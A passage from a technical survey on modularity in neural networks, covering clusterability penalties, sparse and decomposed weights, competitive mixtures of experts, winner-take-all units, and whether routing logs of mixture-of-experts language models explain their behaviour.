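### Training a network to separate

Changes to initialization or training can separate a network's neurons into groups more strongly than ordinary training does. Before training, Filan and colleagues randomly assigned neurons to ten groups, then strengthened the initial weights within groups and weakened those between them. This lowered the n-cut from 8.88 to 5.75 in pruned MNIST networks with no loss of accuracy, but had much less effect in convolutional networks. They also applied a penalty for low clusterability throughout training. In a small pruned network, this lowered the n-cut from 7.11 to 5.51, but test accuracy fell from 93.4 to 89.6 per cent.

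Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*, use a simpler penalty. They divide the neurons on either side of a weight matrix into groups of equal size, pair the groups, and compute

*C* = (sum of squared weights inside paired groups) ÷ (sum of all squared weights)

Training then minimises the prediction error minus λ*C*, where λ sets how much separation matters compared with accuracy. For the four-neuron example above, *C* is (16 + 16)/34, or 0.94. This is higher than the 80 per cent of connection strength that stays inside the groups because squaring gives large weights more influence. The choice of groups is arbitrary. The researchers found that starting from clusters already present in the network made no lasting difference.

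They also measured *C* in ordinary models, using spectral clustering to find the groups. The table gives the results for Pythia-70m, a language model with 70 million parameters, before and after two passes of fine-tuning with the penalty.

| Number of groups | *C* expected by chance | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.98 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.97 |
| 8 | 0.125 | 0.12 | 0.95 |

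By this measure, the ordinary language model had almost no separable groups in these weights, and a short period of training created them. But the penalty applied only to the MLP matrices, and the residual stream still lets the groups in one layer influence those in the next.

The penalty's effect on performance varied. A one-layer transformer learned modular addition, in which sums wrap around like hours on a clock, with its components fully separated and no loss of performance. A version of Gemma with about a billion parameters, fine-tuned on chemistry questions, performed worse with the penalty than without it.

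Separation had little effect on what the groups did. In an image classifier trained with the penalty, one group was necessary and sufficient for recognising trucks, but groups in the classifier trained without it also specialised in particular classes. In Gemma, the groups did not specialise in particular kinds of chemistry question, with or without the penalty. The evidence for GPT-2 is hard to use because Golechha and colleagues interpret the same experiment in opposite ways in the main text and the appendix. They suggest that the groups may be the wrong size for the tasks they tested.

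The penalty made circuits smaller in networks trained on CIFAR-10. For each class, the researchers removed every connection the network did not need. The remaining circuit was on average 61 per cent larger in the ordinary network than in the separated one. Fewer than 0.4 per cent of the network's parameters linked different groups, so deleting them cannot account for the difference. Training must have reorganised the rest. The researchers did not repeat the test on language models because it takes too much computation.

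In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained small language models without using groups. They required nearly all weights to be exactly zero, so each neuron had only a few connections. They then pruned the models to find the parts needed for simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to close a string in Python code. The resulting circuits were much smaller than those of ordinary models with similar performance, and people could often follow them connection by connection. Making the weights sparser reduced the models' abilities, though larger models eased this trade-off. The researchers struggled to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. This kind of sparsity also does not prevent two tasks from sharing neurons.

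### Splitting the weights into overlapping components

All these methods assign each neuron or weight to a group, or decide whether to keep it. If a network stores its features in superposition, such boundaries may cut across its mechanisms. Parameter decomposition instead writes the weights as a sum of components, so one weight can belong to several. Take a matrix that is the sum of two simpler ones:

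| Matrix | First row | Second row |
|---|---|---|
| Whole | 2, 1 | 1, 2 |
| Component 1 | 1.5, 1.5 | 1.5, 1.5 |
| Component 2 | 0.5, −0.5 | −0.5, 0.5 |

For the input (1, 1), the whole matrix and component 1 both give (3, 3), while component 2 gives zero. For the input (1, −1), component 2 produces the entire output. If the network receives inputs only along these two directions, it has two separate mechanisms, but each uses all four weights, so no division of the neurons or mask on the weights would isolate either one.

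Attribution-based parameter decomposition, which Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues introduced in 2025, searches for such components with three objectives. The components must add up to the original weights, each input should need as few of them as possible, and each component should be as simple as possible. For each input, the method uses gradients to estimate how much each component affects the output. It then runs the network with only the most important components and penalises any change in the output.

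Later that year, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey replaced this estimate with random ablations in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*. They restricted each component to a rank-1 matrix, like the two in the example, and trained a small function to predict its importance for a given input. The method leaves a component with importance 1 intact and multiplies one with importance 0 by a random number between 0 and 1. If the predictions are right, the output should hardly change, whatever the random numbers are. The method therefore runs the causal test as part of the search, and it tests many components together, which should help to expose redundant ones.

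Both papers used small artificial networks, including some that stored features in superposition. The researchers knew how these networks worked in advance, so they could check the components against the known mechanisms. Researchers have no such reference for an ordinary language model, so components found there would still need the tests of necessity, sufficiency and prediction set out in the previous section.

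## How does competition between units decide which of them learn?

The penalties described in the previous section separated groups of neurons but did little to give them different functions. Competition acts on the learning signal instead of the connections. If parts of a network compete for each training example, and mainly the winner learns from it, small initial differences between the parts can grow into specialized functions. Recording the winner also shows which part each example mainly trained.

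### From a shared error to a competitive one

When one network learns several subtasks, the corrections for one disturb weights that another relies on. To reduce this interference, *Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts* (Jacobs, Jordan and colleagues, 1991) uses several small networks, called experts, and a gating network, which later work often calls a router. All of them receive the same input. The gating network gives each expert *i* a positive weight *p*ᵢ, and these weights add up to 1.

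Earlier systems of this kind blended the experts' outputs *o*ᵢ and trained on the error of the blend. For a desired output *d*,

*y* = Σ *p*ⱼ*o*ⱼ

*E* = ½(*d* − *y*)²

Gradient descent moves each output against its gradient, which gives

push on expert *i* = *p*ᵢ(*d* − *y*)

The term in brackets is the same for every expert, because it contains the blended output rather than the expert's own. Suppose the target is 4, two experts output 3 and 0, and each has a gate weight of 0.5. The blend is 1.5, which is 2.5 too low, so both experts receive a push of 1.25, even though one missed the target by 1 and the other by 4. If the second expert's output now rises to 6, the blend becomes 4.5 and the push on the first expert changes to −0.25. Training would now lower the first expert's output, even though it is still 3 and already too low. Each expert learns to cancel the error that the others leave,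 and according to Jacobs and colleagues this tends to produce solutions that use many experts for every case.

One remedy is to treat the gate weights as the probabilities of picking a single expert, and to minimise the expected error, ½ Σ *p*ᵢ(*d* − *o*ᵢ)². The push on expert *i* is then *p*ᵢ(*d* − *o*ᵢ), which moves each expert's output toward the target itself. But in the example the push is 0.5 for the better expert and 2 for the worse one, so the better expert learns less from the case.

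Jacobs and colleagues got better results with a third loss:

*E* = −log Σ *p*ⱼ exp(−½(*d* − *o*ⱼ)²)

It treats each expert's output as the centre of a bell curve with a variance of 1, and measures how improbable the target is under the mixture of these curves. Call the sum *S*. Only its *i*-th term depends on *o*ᵢ, and the derivative of that term is the term itself times (*d* − *o*ᵢ). Since the derivative of log *S* is 1/*S* times the derivative of *S*,

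push on expert *i* = *h*ᵢ(*d* − *o*ᵢ), where *h*ᵢ = *p*ᵢ exp(−½(*d* − *o*ᵢ)²) / *S*

The factor *h*ᵢ is the expert's share of the sum, called its responsibility for the case. In the example, the better expert's term is 0.5 × e^(−0.5) = 0.3033 and the other's is 0.5 × e^(−8) = 0.0002. The responsibilities are 0.9994 and 0.0006, and multiplying them by the errors of 1 and 4 gives the last row of the table.

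| Loss | Push on the expert with output 3 | Push on the expert with output 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Error of the blend | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Expected error | 0.5 | 2 |
| Competitive loss | 0.999 | 0.002 |

The experts still affect one another, because their responsibilities add up to 1. If the second expert's output rose to 6, the push on the first would fall to 0.82. It would still point towards the target, because another expert can change the size of the push but not its sign.

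The gating network learns from the same loss. It computes a score for each expert and turns the scores into gate weights. Training changes expert *i*'s score in proportion to *h*ᵢ − *p*ᵢ, its responsibility minus its gate weight. In this example, the better expert's score rises by 0.499 times the learning rate and the other's falls by the same amount. Responsibilities depend on the target, so they exist only during training. They show which expert an example updated, but finding out which expert the finished network uses requires the gate weights.

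### What the first experts learned

Jacobs and colleagues tested the competitive loss on four vowels spoken by 75 men, women and children. The inputs were two resonant frequencies of each vowel, and each expert could separate classes only with a straight line. Mixtures of four or eight experts took about 1,100 passes through the data to reach a fixed error, while ordinary networks with roughly as many parameters took 2,200 to 2,400. Every system classified 90 per cent of the vowels from new speakers correctly, so competition sped up learning but did not improve accuracy.

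At the start, the gate weights were equal and all the experts moved towards the same compromise boundary. Once one expert received slightly more error from one pair of similar vowels, the experts diverged. Some learned to separate the vowels of "heed" and "hid", and others learned to separate the second pair. In every run, all but two or three experts ended with gate weights of practically zero.

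Nowlan and Hinton (1990), in *Evaluation of Adaptive Mixtures of Competing Experts*, found that the division among experts on a vowel task depended strongly on the gating network's input, so the task alone does not determine it.

### Competition inside a layer

Single units can compete too, without a gating network. In 2013 Srivastava, Masci and colleagues, in *Compete to Compute*, introduced local winner-take-all (LWTA) blocks into networks trained by backpropagation. A year later, Srivastava, Masci and colleagues (2014), in *Understanding Locally Competitive Networks*, described these blocks and two better-known kinds of unit as local gates. Each kind turns a unit's total input into an output:

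- A rectified linear unit (ReLU) passes its input on if it is positive and otherwise outputs zero. In effect it competes with the fixed value 0.
- In an LWTA block, the unit with the largest input passes it on and the others output zero.
- A maxout block also passes on the largest input, but all its units share one set of outgoing weights.

| Inputs to two units | Two ReLUs | LWTA block | Maxout block |
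|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 and 0.5 | 0.8 and 0.5 | 0.8 and 0 | 0.8 |
| 0.8 and −0.5 | 0.8 and 0 | 0.8 and 0 | 0.8 |
| −0.2 and −0.5 | 0 and 0 | −0.2 and 0 | −0.2 |

A gate that blocks a unit's output also blocks its learning. By the gradient rule from the first section, a losing unit's outgoing weights get no correction because the unit has no activity, and its incoming weights get none because no error reaches it. Each example therefore trains only one unit in each local winner-take-all (LWTA) block, whereas with two ReLUs it may train both or neither. The units in a maxout block have separate incoming weights but share their outgoing weights, which are trained no matter which unit wins.

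For LWTA blocks and ReLUs, a record of the active units shows both which units the network used for a training example and which units that example could update. A unit wins its LWTA block by having the largest input, even if the other unit would have reduced the error more, whereas an expert gains responsibility when its output is close to the target. Training therefore has to make the unit that reduces the error most also have the largest input. But LWTA needs no separate gate or special loss, and the possible subnetworks share most of their parameters. A layer of 500 blocks with two units each can have any of 2⁵⁰⁰ combinations of active units.

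Networks that learn by local rules instead of backpropagation have long used the same kind of competition. In the hard version, only the neuron with the highest activation updates its weights. *Advancing the Biological Plausibility and Efficacy of Hebbian Convolutional Neural Networks* (2025) traces this version to Rumelhart and Zipser's 1985 work. *Hebbian Learning with Global Direction* (2026) uses a softer version, in which a softmax turns the neurons' activity into shares. Units can also compete in auctions, which a later section describes.

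### Does competition protect what a network has learned?

Networks that learn a second task often lose the first, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. If different inputs use different units, training on new data should do less damage. The 2013 study by Srivastava and colleagues tested this with handwritten digits:

1. Train a network to tell the digits 0 to 4 apart until the training error reaches a fixed level, and save its output weights.
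2. Replace the output weights with random ones and train the network on the digits 5 to 9 to the same level.
3. Restore the saved output weights and test the network on the digits 0 to 4 again.

Each network had three layers of 1,000 units. The third type used sigmoid units, whose smooth response leaves all of them active. The figures are averages over ten random starting points.

| Units | Error on 0–4 after step 1 | Error on 0–4 after step 3 |
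|---|---|---|
| LWTA, blocks of two | 1.55% | 6.12% |
| ReLU | 1.30% | 16.63% |
| Sigmoid | 1.38% | 57.84% |

Restoring the output weights means the test measures damage only to the hidden layers. The results varied between runs by 3.4 percentage points for LWTA and 6.1 for ReLU. With other learning rates and momentum settings, the LWTA network usually remembered about twice as well as the ReLU network. Srivastava and colleagues suggest that training on new digits hardly affects units for features specific to the old digits. This is plausible, but the experiment measured errors, not which weights changed.

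Later comparisons were less favourable to LWTA. In *An Empirical Investigation of Catastrophic Forgetting in Gradient-Based Neural Networks* (2013), Goodfellow, Mirza and colleagues objected that the original experiment used only one pair of tasks and the same settings for all networks. They tested sigmoid, ReLU, LWTA and maxout units on three pairs of tasks, with and without dropout, and trained 25 networks with random settings for each combination. One pair used the same digits with the pixels rearranged, another used reviews of two kinds of product, and the third combined reviews with digits. The ranking of the units changed from pair to pair. Dropout helped in every case, and when it was used, only maxout was always among the best compromises between performance on the old task and the new one. In *Less-forgetful Learning for Domain Expansion in Deep Neural Networks* (2017), LWTA performed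 about as well as ReLU, and neither LWTA nor maxout significantly affected forgetting.

An LWTA block doesn't reserve units for old data. One unit in the block wins on each new image and learns from it. If the winners for an old image and a new one were unrelated, the new image would update half of the units that the old one uses. How well old learning is protected depends on whether training happens to steer the two tasks towards different winners, so it isn't surprising that protection varies with the tasks.

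### Recording which units are active

In their 2014 study, Srivastava and colleagues recorded the active units as a string of ones and zeros, with a 1 for every unit that passed on its input. They took the strings from the last hidden layer, which had 1,000 units in one ReLU network. When they arranged the strings for 10,000 test digits on a plane so that similar strings lay close together, ten clusters appeared, one for each digit. The arrangement also showed some of the network's mistakes, such as fours whose strings lay among those of the nines. In an untrained network, the same layer showed no such structure, but the first layer showed some, presumably because similar images activate similar sets of units even before learning.

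To measure how much information the strings contain, the researchers classified each test image by the labels of the training images with the most similar strings. They did not use how strongly each unit responded.

| Images | Units | Error of the network | Error from the strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | ReLU | 1.61% | 1.58% |
| MNIST digits | LWTA, with dropout | 1.42% | 1.54% |
| MNIST digits | Maxout, with dropout | 1.16% | 1.31% |
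| CIFAR-10 | Maxout | 9.94% | 11.36% |
| CIFAR-100 | Maxout | 34.49% | 43.63% |

On digits the strings did almost as well as the network itself, but on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, they did much worse. On ImageNet, which has a thousand classes, the network's five best guesses left out the correct class for 13.5 per cent of images, and the five best guesses based on the strings left it out for 20.4 per cent.

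The strings also settle early in training. In one run on MNIST, the average unit switched on or off for about 20 per cent of the training images between the first passes through the data. After about three passes, it switched for fewer than 5 per cent, so each image mostly kept training the same units. But in a layer of 1,000 units, a rate of 5 per cent still means that 50 units change state for a typical image between passes.

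### What an active unit proves

These results show that the whole pattern identifies the class, which it can do even if no unit belongs to any class. Suppose that unit A is active for the digits 3 and 8, unit B for 3 and 5, and unit C for 8 and 5. The strings are 110 for a 3, 101 for an 8 and 011 for a 5. Each string identifies a single digit, although every unit is active for two.

Digits have to share many units in an LWTA layer with blocks of two, because each image activates half of the units. An average unit is therefore active for half of all images, the equivalent of five digits out of ten. Srivastava and colleagues (2013) measured the overlap by listing, for each digit, the units that were active in at least 90 per cent of its images. Similar digits such as 3 and 8 had more of these units in common than dissimilar ones such as 1 and 2. Training made the lists much less alike, but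 they still overlapped.

A record of activity also doesn't show how much each unit affects the network's output. An active unit may have outgoing weights so small that later layers hardly respond to it, and a silent unit may be a backup, like those that McGrath and colleagues found in a language model. In the block with inputs of 0.8 and 0.5, setting the winner's output to zero after the competition leaves the block silent, but deleting the winner before the competition lets the other unit pass on 0.5 through its own outgoing weights. Neither of the two LWTA studies switched off the recorded units to test their effects.

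### Do gates find sensible divisions?

A system of separate experts should be easier to trace than a layer of competing units, because there are few experts and they share no weights. Krishnamurthy and Watkins (2021), in *Interpretability in Gated Modular Neural Networks*, hoped to use such a system to trace mistakes to their source. If each expert handles its own set of classes, a wrong answer comes either from the gate, which chose the wrong expert, or from an expert that misclassified an input from one of its own classes.

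On an artificial task with six clusters of points in a plane, training on the blended output repeatedly gave each expert its own classes. Training to minimise the expected error did not, which is the opposite of what the 1991 argument would suggest. But that version used the intermediate loss described above, not the competitive loss that Jacobs and colleagues preferred. For real images, Krishnamurthy and Watkins report results only for the blended version.

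The gate divided the images poorly. When it had five experts for all ten MNIST digits, it used only three of the experts, and one of them handled most of the images. The gate divided sevens and nines between two experts. When the researchers mixed digits with pictures of clothing, they expected the gate to keep the two kinds apart, but one expert learned both sandals and fours.

They then checked whether better divisions exist:

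1. Train each of five experts on one pair of digits, freeze them, and train a gate to choose between them. The gate learned to pick the right expert for each digit.
2. Freeze this gate and train five new experts with it.
3. Do the same with a gate that had learned together with untrained experts, and compare the results.

In *Improving Expert Specialization in Mixture of Experts* (Krishnamurthy, Watkins and Gärtner, 2023), the hand-made division lowered the test error, averaged over five runs, from 12 to 8 per cent on digits and from 15 to 10 per cent on the mixture of digits and clothing. So there are good divisions that ordinary joint training doesn't find. It is less clear that the hand-made division helped because it made sense to a person. It also used all the experts, while the jointly trained version left some idle, and a gate that can already sort digits into five pairs has done much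 of the classification itself.

### Collapse onto a few experts

In the extreme case, the gate sends every input to the same expert. Kirsch and colleagues call this module collapse, and it leaves a system no different from a single network. It can begin as in the worked example, where a single step with a learning rate of 1 raises the better expert's gate weight from 0.5 to 0.73. If the next input is similar and both experts are equally far from the target, their responsibilities equal their gate weights, so the favoured expert receives a push 2.7 times as strong as the other's. It then improves faster, which raises its gate weight again.

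Krishnamurthy and Watkins produced this effect deliberately by giving one of two experts a higher learning rate. The faster expert took more and more of the examples, leaving the slower one too few to learn from. They also describe the reverse failure, in which an expert gives the same answer to every input and the gate does all the classification.

The usual remedy is a penalty for uneven use, of the kind that Shazeer and colleagues introduced in 2017. It did even out the use of the experts in these experiments, but the gate still split the digit 7 between two experts and the digit 2 between another two. Krishnamurthy and colleagues measure the different aspects separately, using entropy, which is zero when one option is certain and highest when all are equally likely. For two experts, in bits:

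| What the gate does | Entropy for a single image | Entropy of average use |
|---|---|---|
| Sends every image to expert 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Sends each image to one expert, half to each | 0 | 1 |
| Gives both experts equal weight on every image | 1 | 1 |

The even use of experts in the second row doesn't show that each has a distinct job, because a gate that assigned images to experts at random would produce the same numbers. The researchers therefore also measure the mutual information between the chosen expert and the class, which is zero for a random assignment and 1 bit if each expert handles five of ten equally common classes.

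They propose two changes. One is a penalty that encourages the gate to send similar images to the same expert and dissimilar images to different ones. The other lets the gate use what the experts compute for an image, so every expert has to run on every image during training. With either change, training still determines how the images are divided among the experts. Designers of multi-task systems also typically encourage specialisation through the gate and added penalties, without fixing which tasks an expert may serve, according to the survey *Mixture-of-Experts in Remote Sensing* (2026).

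### Winners drawn at random

Later versions of LWTA choose the winner by chance. In *Local Competition and Stochasticity for Adversarial Robustness in Deep Learning*, Panousis, Chatzis and colleagues (2021) convert the inputs of a block's units into probabilities with a softmax and use these to pick the winner at random. Inputs of 0.8 and 0.5 give probabilities of 0.57 and 0.43, so the weaker unit often wins. The method also learns which connections each layer needs.

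They wanted to make networks harder to fool with small, deliberate changes to an image. One of their networks, with blocks of two, classified 99.2 per cent of ordinary MNIST digits correctly and 93.5 per cent under a standard attack. An established defence with ten times as many parameters reached 98.5 and 92.5 per cent. A network of the same size as theirs but with blocks of four classified only 96.1 per cent of ordinary digits correctly.

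When winning units are chosen at random, a record of which units were used is harder to interpret, because the same image can activate different units each time. Panousis and colleagues run the network five times on each input and average the outputs. A usage record would similarly need to show the share of runs in which each unit won, because a single run could miss a unit that matters in most of the others.

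*Winner-Take-All Spiking Transformer for Language Modeling* (2026) uses winner-take-all layers for a different purpose, to save energy and keep attention on the most relevant token in a transformer whose units communicate in pulses. Because a hard choice of winner has no useful gradient, training substitutes an artificial one. Such a gradient can also update units that lost, and a record of the winners then no longer shows which units learned. Stochastic LWTA blocks do not appear to have spread to large models. Competition in those models occurs mainly in sparse mixture-of-experts layers, where a router selects a few experts for each token.

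## Do the routing records of mixture-of-experts models explain what they do?

Developers use mixture-of-experts models mainly to save computation. As a by-product, these models can log which experts processed each token, much like the records that Srivastava and colleagues took from layers of competing units. The experts' log should be easier to read than those records because there are few experts and each has separate weights. But an expert can run and contribute almost nothing, or serve purposes that have little in common. Researchers also disagree about how to interpret the log's entries.

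### How the router picks experts

A mixture-of-experts layer takes the place of a transformer's MLP layer. It contains several MLPs, the experts, and a router, while all tokens still share the attention heads and embeddings. For a token with the value *x*, the router multiplies *x* by a matrix to get one score *h*ᵢ per expert. A softmax turns the scores into positive gate weights that add up to 1:

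*g*ᵢ = exp(*h*ᵢ) / Σ exp(*h*ⱼ)

The layer runs only the *k* experts with the largest gate weights and adds up their weighted outputs:

*y* = Σ *g*ᵢ*E*ᵢ(*x*), summed over the selected experts

Some models first rescale the selected gate weights so that they add up to 1 again. *RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026) reports that typical layers have 8 to 128 experts and that mixture-of-experts models can use as little as 2 to 15 per cent of their parameters on an input. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b selects 4 of 32 experts in each layer, and OLMoE-1B-7B, an open research model, selects 8 of 64. The router chooses experts before they run, whereas the competitive loss of 1991 assigned credit by how close each expert came to the target.

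To stop the router from collapsing onto a few experts, developers usually add a balancing loss. Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025), in *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, give a standard version:

balancing loss = α*N* Σ *f*ₑ*P*ₑ

Here *N* is the number of experts, *f*ₑ the share of the batch that goes to expert *e*, *P*ₑ the expert's average gate weight over the batch, and α a small constant such as 0.01. If four experts share the work evenly, every *f* and *P* is 0.25, and the loss is α × 1. If all tokens go to one expert with an average gate weight of 0.7, the loss is α × 2.8. The shares *f* are counts and have no useful gradient, so training reduces the loss through *P*, pushing down hardest on the gate weights of the busiest experts. A token's route therefore depends on how busy the experts were with other tokens during training, as well as on the token itself.

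### What one token updates

In this example, a layer has four experts, and the router selects two. For simplicity, the token's value is a single number, *x* = 1, and each expert multiplies it by one weight. The output is 0.5 × 2 + 0.3 × 4 = 2.2. The error signal at the output is 1, which means the output is too high.

| Expert | Gate weight | Expert's weight | Selected | Gradient of the expert's weight | Gradient of its router score |
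|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 2 | Yes | 0.5 | −0.10 |
| B | 0.3 | 4 | Yes | 0.3 | 0.54 |
| C | 0.15 | 5 | No | 0 | −0.33 |
| D | 0.05 | 1 | No | 0 | −0.11 |

The gradient of a selected expert's weight is the error signal times the gate weight times the input. *Routing in Gradient Space* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2026) gives the general form, in which the gate weight multiplies the whole error signal that reaches an expert. Experts C and D are missing from the sum, which is equivalent to a gate weight of zero, so the token does not directly update them.

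The gradient of a router score is the product of the error signal, the expert's gate weight, and the expert's output minus the layer's output. If an expert did not run, its output counts as 0. For B the gradient is 0.3 × (4 − 2.2) = 0.54. Training moves each score against its gradient, so it lowers B's score and raises the other three. C's score rises even though C did not run and its output of 5 would have overshot more than any other expert's. In models that rescale the selected gate weights, the scores of C and D get no gradient from this token.

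The error signal also travels back to everything that produced *x*, including the attention heads, the embeddings and the experts that the token used in earlier layers. It travels through A and B, through the router, and along the residual stream, which bypasses the layer. Every token therefore trains the shared parts, but it directly trains only a few experts in each layer.

C and D may still change during the same training step. The router may have sent them another token from the batch, or momentum may move their weights. Their behaviour can also change while their weights stay fixed, because the attention layers before them now produce different inputs.

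### What a complete log leaves out

gpt-oss-20b uses four experts per token in each of its 24 layers, so a log of expert use has 96 entries per token. None of them describes the attention layers. Suppose that, in a larger version of the refund network, expert 7 grants any request that looks recent. Fine-tuning then changes only an attention head, which now makes late requests look recent. If the router sends late requests to expert 7 both before and after fine-tuning, the log stays the same, although the network now grants late requests it used to refuse.

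An entry in the routing record also doesn't show how much the expert contributed. Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, point out that an expert may output a vector near zero even after the router has selected it, so they measure its contribution as its gate weight times the length of its output. An expert with a gate weight of 0.5 and an output of length 0.1 contributes 0.05, while one with a gate weight of 0.3 and an output of length 4 contributes 1.2. Gate weights alone would rank the first expert higher. Even a large contribution doesn't prove that the behaviour depends on the expert, since later layers may compensate for its removal.

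### Subjects or tokens?

A routing log would still be informative if each expert had one recognisable job. Herbst and colleagues describe two opposing views in earlier work on what experts specialise in. The papers on OLMoE and on DeepSeek's models reported that experts adapt to broad subjects such as biology or programming. Studies of OpenMoE and Mixtral found that experts respond mainly to particular tokens or to syntax. The Mixtral paper compared texts from different sources, such as scientific papers and code, and found no obvious pattern by topic in which experts were chosen.

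Lasy and colleagues repeated the Mixtral test on gpt-oss-20b, using about 10 million tokens from 16 parts of the Pile, a large text collection. For each expert and each part, they divided the part's share of the expert's tokens by its share of all tokens. If code makes up 10 per cent of the text and 12 per cent of an expert's tokens, the ratio is 1.2. Most ratios were close to 1 in an early, a middle and a late layer, though some experts received far more than their share of code or scientific papers. If the experts specialised in these subjects, many ratios would be near 0 and a few would be very high. The test rules out that experts divide the work by the Pile's parts, but they could still specialise in subjects that cut across those parts.

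### Experts as fine-grained specialists

Herbst and colleagues think that both earlier views use the wrong level of detail. They first compared single neurons in experts with those in the MLP layers of ordinary (dense) models. They tested 12 models on 58 concepts, including parts of speech, features of program code and elements of the typesetting language LaTeX. For each concept, they collected 5,000 tokens, half of them positive examples, and trained a simple classifier to recognise the concept using between 1 and 64 neurons. If one neuron is enough, that neuron represents the concept cleanly.

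Classifiers that read a single neuron were often nearly perfect on experts but did much worse on dense layers. The gap was smaller for classifiers that read more neurons. Classifiers did better on OLMoE than on OLMo-7B, a dense model from the same family that uses seven times as many parameters per token, so a larger parameter count does not explain the difference. They also did better on models that select a smaller share of their experts. Scores were noticeably lower for Mixtral, which uses a quarter of its experts at a time, than for Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses about 6 per cent.

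The comparison favours experts in two ways. First, for every concept, the researchers reported the best result from any layer and, in mixture-of-experts models, from any expert. The best of many candidates tends to score higher, and OLMoE has 1,024 candidates (64 experts in each of 16 layers), while a dense model has only one per layer. Second, each expert's classifier used only the tokens that the router had sent to that expert, so, as the researchers acknowledge, the router had already done some of the sorting. Experts work this way in practice, but part of the cleanness may come from the router.

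They then turned to whole experts. For each expert in 14 layers of three models, they found the 20 texts in which it made its strongest contributions and asked a language model for a one-sentence label. Some of the labelled experts had very narrow roles:

- An expert in an early layer of OLMoE responds to chemical word endings, such as "amine" in "glutamine", and promotes further word fragments.
- Another in OLMoE's fifth layer handles patents and legal citations.
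- One in OLMoE's last layer promotes the brackets that close a LaTeX expression.
- A late expert in Qwen3 responds to the provinces, counties and districts of Iran.

To check each label, a second language model classified 10 positive and 10 negative examples as fitting it or not. The F1 score was above 0.8 for most experts.

A further test used the labels to predict what experts would do in new sentences. In "We need to address the elephant in the room", for example, the expert should become active at the last "the" and raise the score of "room". The researchers picked ten random experts from each of three OLMoE layers and calculated how much each added directly to the score of the expected word. In most cases the expert was the top contributor in its layer or among the top eight. On sentences written for other experts, the router left the expert out 80 per cent of the time.

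OLMoE selects 8 of 64 experts, so an expert picked at random would not be selected for 87.5 per cent of tokens, and a figure of 80 per cent for other experts' sentences is not evidence of specificity. Since only eight experts run, any selected expert that pushes towards the expected word is also bound to be among the top eight. The test does show that the router selected the labelled experts for matching sentences far more often than chance would. The researchers calculated the experts' direct contributions but did not switch the experts off, so the test was not an intervention.

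They also divided the vocabulary into between 10 and 5,000 clusters and measured how far the vocabulary that an expert promotes departs from the average for its layer. In OLMoE's late layers, the departure was much larger with 5,000 clusters than with 10, which they interpret as specialisation in narrow tasks. Part of the difference is expected, because finer categories generally raise a score of this kind. For example, an expert that promotes only closing brackets may look average in a category that contains all brackets.

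### One expert, unrelated features

Lasy and colleagues start by arguing that text contains far more fine-grained subjects than a layer has experts, so each expert has to handle many of them. The subjects an expert handles could be related, like anatomy, diseases and medical procedures, or have nothing in common.

To find out, they used sparse autoencoders to extract features from the residual stream, and estimated how much each feature helps an expert get selected. Suppose the router selects two experts and the three highest scores are 3.0, 2.5 and 2.2. The expert with 2.5 is selected by a margin of 0.3. If a feature contributes 0.5 to that margin, the router would not select the expert without that feature. The researchers favoured features that contribute more when the router selects the expert than when it doesn't.

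For each expert, they took the 20 best features, had a language model describe them, and sorted the descriptions into about 50 clusters by meaning. The features of an expert with one subject should all fall into a single cluster, while random features would fall into 16.6 clusters on average. In the deepest layers tested, an expert's features fell into an average of 10.8 clusters for OLMoE and 11.3 for gpt-oss-20b, roughly two-thirds of the way from a single subject to chance. One expert responded both to preprocessor directives in C and C++ code and to herbs and spices. Another responded to medical conditions and electronic components.

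A single cluster is a demanding standard, because a broad subject such as medicine could easily span several of the 50 clusters. The method also assigned each feature to only one expert, which may have left some experts with more miscellaneous features when two handled the same subject. An expert for both herbs and C code still doesn't look like a specialist, but the averages may overstate how mixed the experts are.

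The features predicted routing. In a middle layer of gpt-oss-20b, classifiers based on them reached an F1 score of 0.73, compared with 0.59 for equally sparse classifiers based on raw residual stream values and 0.30 for a method that used only the token's identity. The researchers then gave a language model examples of 45 features per expert and asked it to describe when the router selects that expert. They included texts in which the feature was present but the router had chosen other experts, so that the description could distinguish the two cases. A second model used the descriptions to predict which experts the router would select in new texts, scoring 0.49 on gpt-oss-20b and 0.60 on OLMoE.

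### Do the two findings conflict?

The scores of the two labelling methods are not comparable, because a model that answered yes to everything would score much higher on one test than on the other.

| | One-sentence labels | Descriptions based on 45 features |
|---|---|---|
| What they describe | When the expert contributes most | When the router selects the expert |
| Positive examples in the test | 50% | 15% |
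| F1 score for always answering yes | 0.67 | 0.26 |
| F1 score reported | Above 0.8 for most experts | 0.49 and 0.60 |

Lasy and colleagues also evaluated the one-sentence method with a stricter test of their own. It scored 0.38 on gpt-oss-20b and 0.31 on OLMoE, where a simple list of the tokens most often sent to each expert scored higher. For 19 per cent of OLMoE's experts, the label was so narrow that it scored zero.

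Neither study found that experts divide text into broad subjects. Clean neurons are also compatible with mixed experts, because an expert could have one neuron for herbs and another for preprocessor directives. The studies do conflict over whether a short label can describe an expert. The second study has stronger evidence, because a label based on an expert's 20 strongest texts can easily miss most of its work. If an expert processes 1,000 tokens and makes its largest contributions on 50 closing brackets, the label "closes brackets" would fit those contributions perfectly but cover only 5 per cent of the tokens it processes.

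The narrow label might still be more useful if the expert contributes almost nothing on the other 950 tokens, which is why Herbst and colleagues looked at contributions. But a routing log shows only which experts were selected, and even the longer descriptions predict selection poorly. In one version of the test on gpt-oss-20b, when the second model predicted that the router would select the expert, it was right only 47 per cent of the time. To settle which description matters more, researchers would have to remove experts and see whether the model loses one ability or many.

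Some existing results suggest that routing records can help explain what a model does. Lasy and colleagues report that other researchers have removed half of a model's experts while keeping most of its ability to write code, and have found experts that favour particular languages. Small sets of experts have also been linked to refusals. These results show that an expert takes part in a task, but they don't rule out other roles. An expert may often process Spanish text even though Spanish is only a small fraction of what it processes.

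### Why experts may be clean inside and mixed overall

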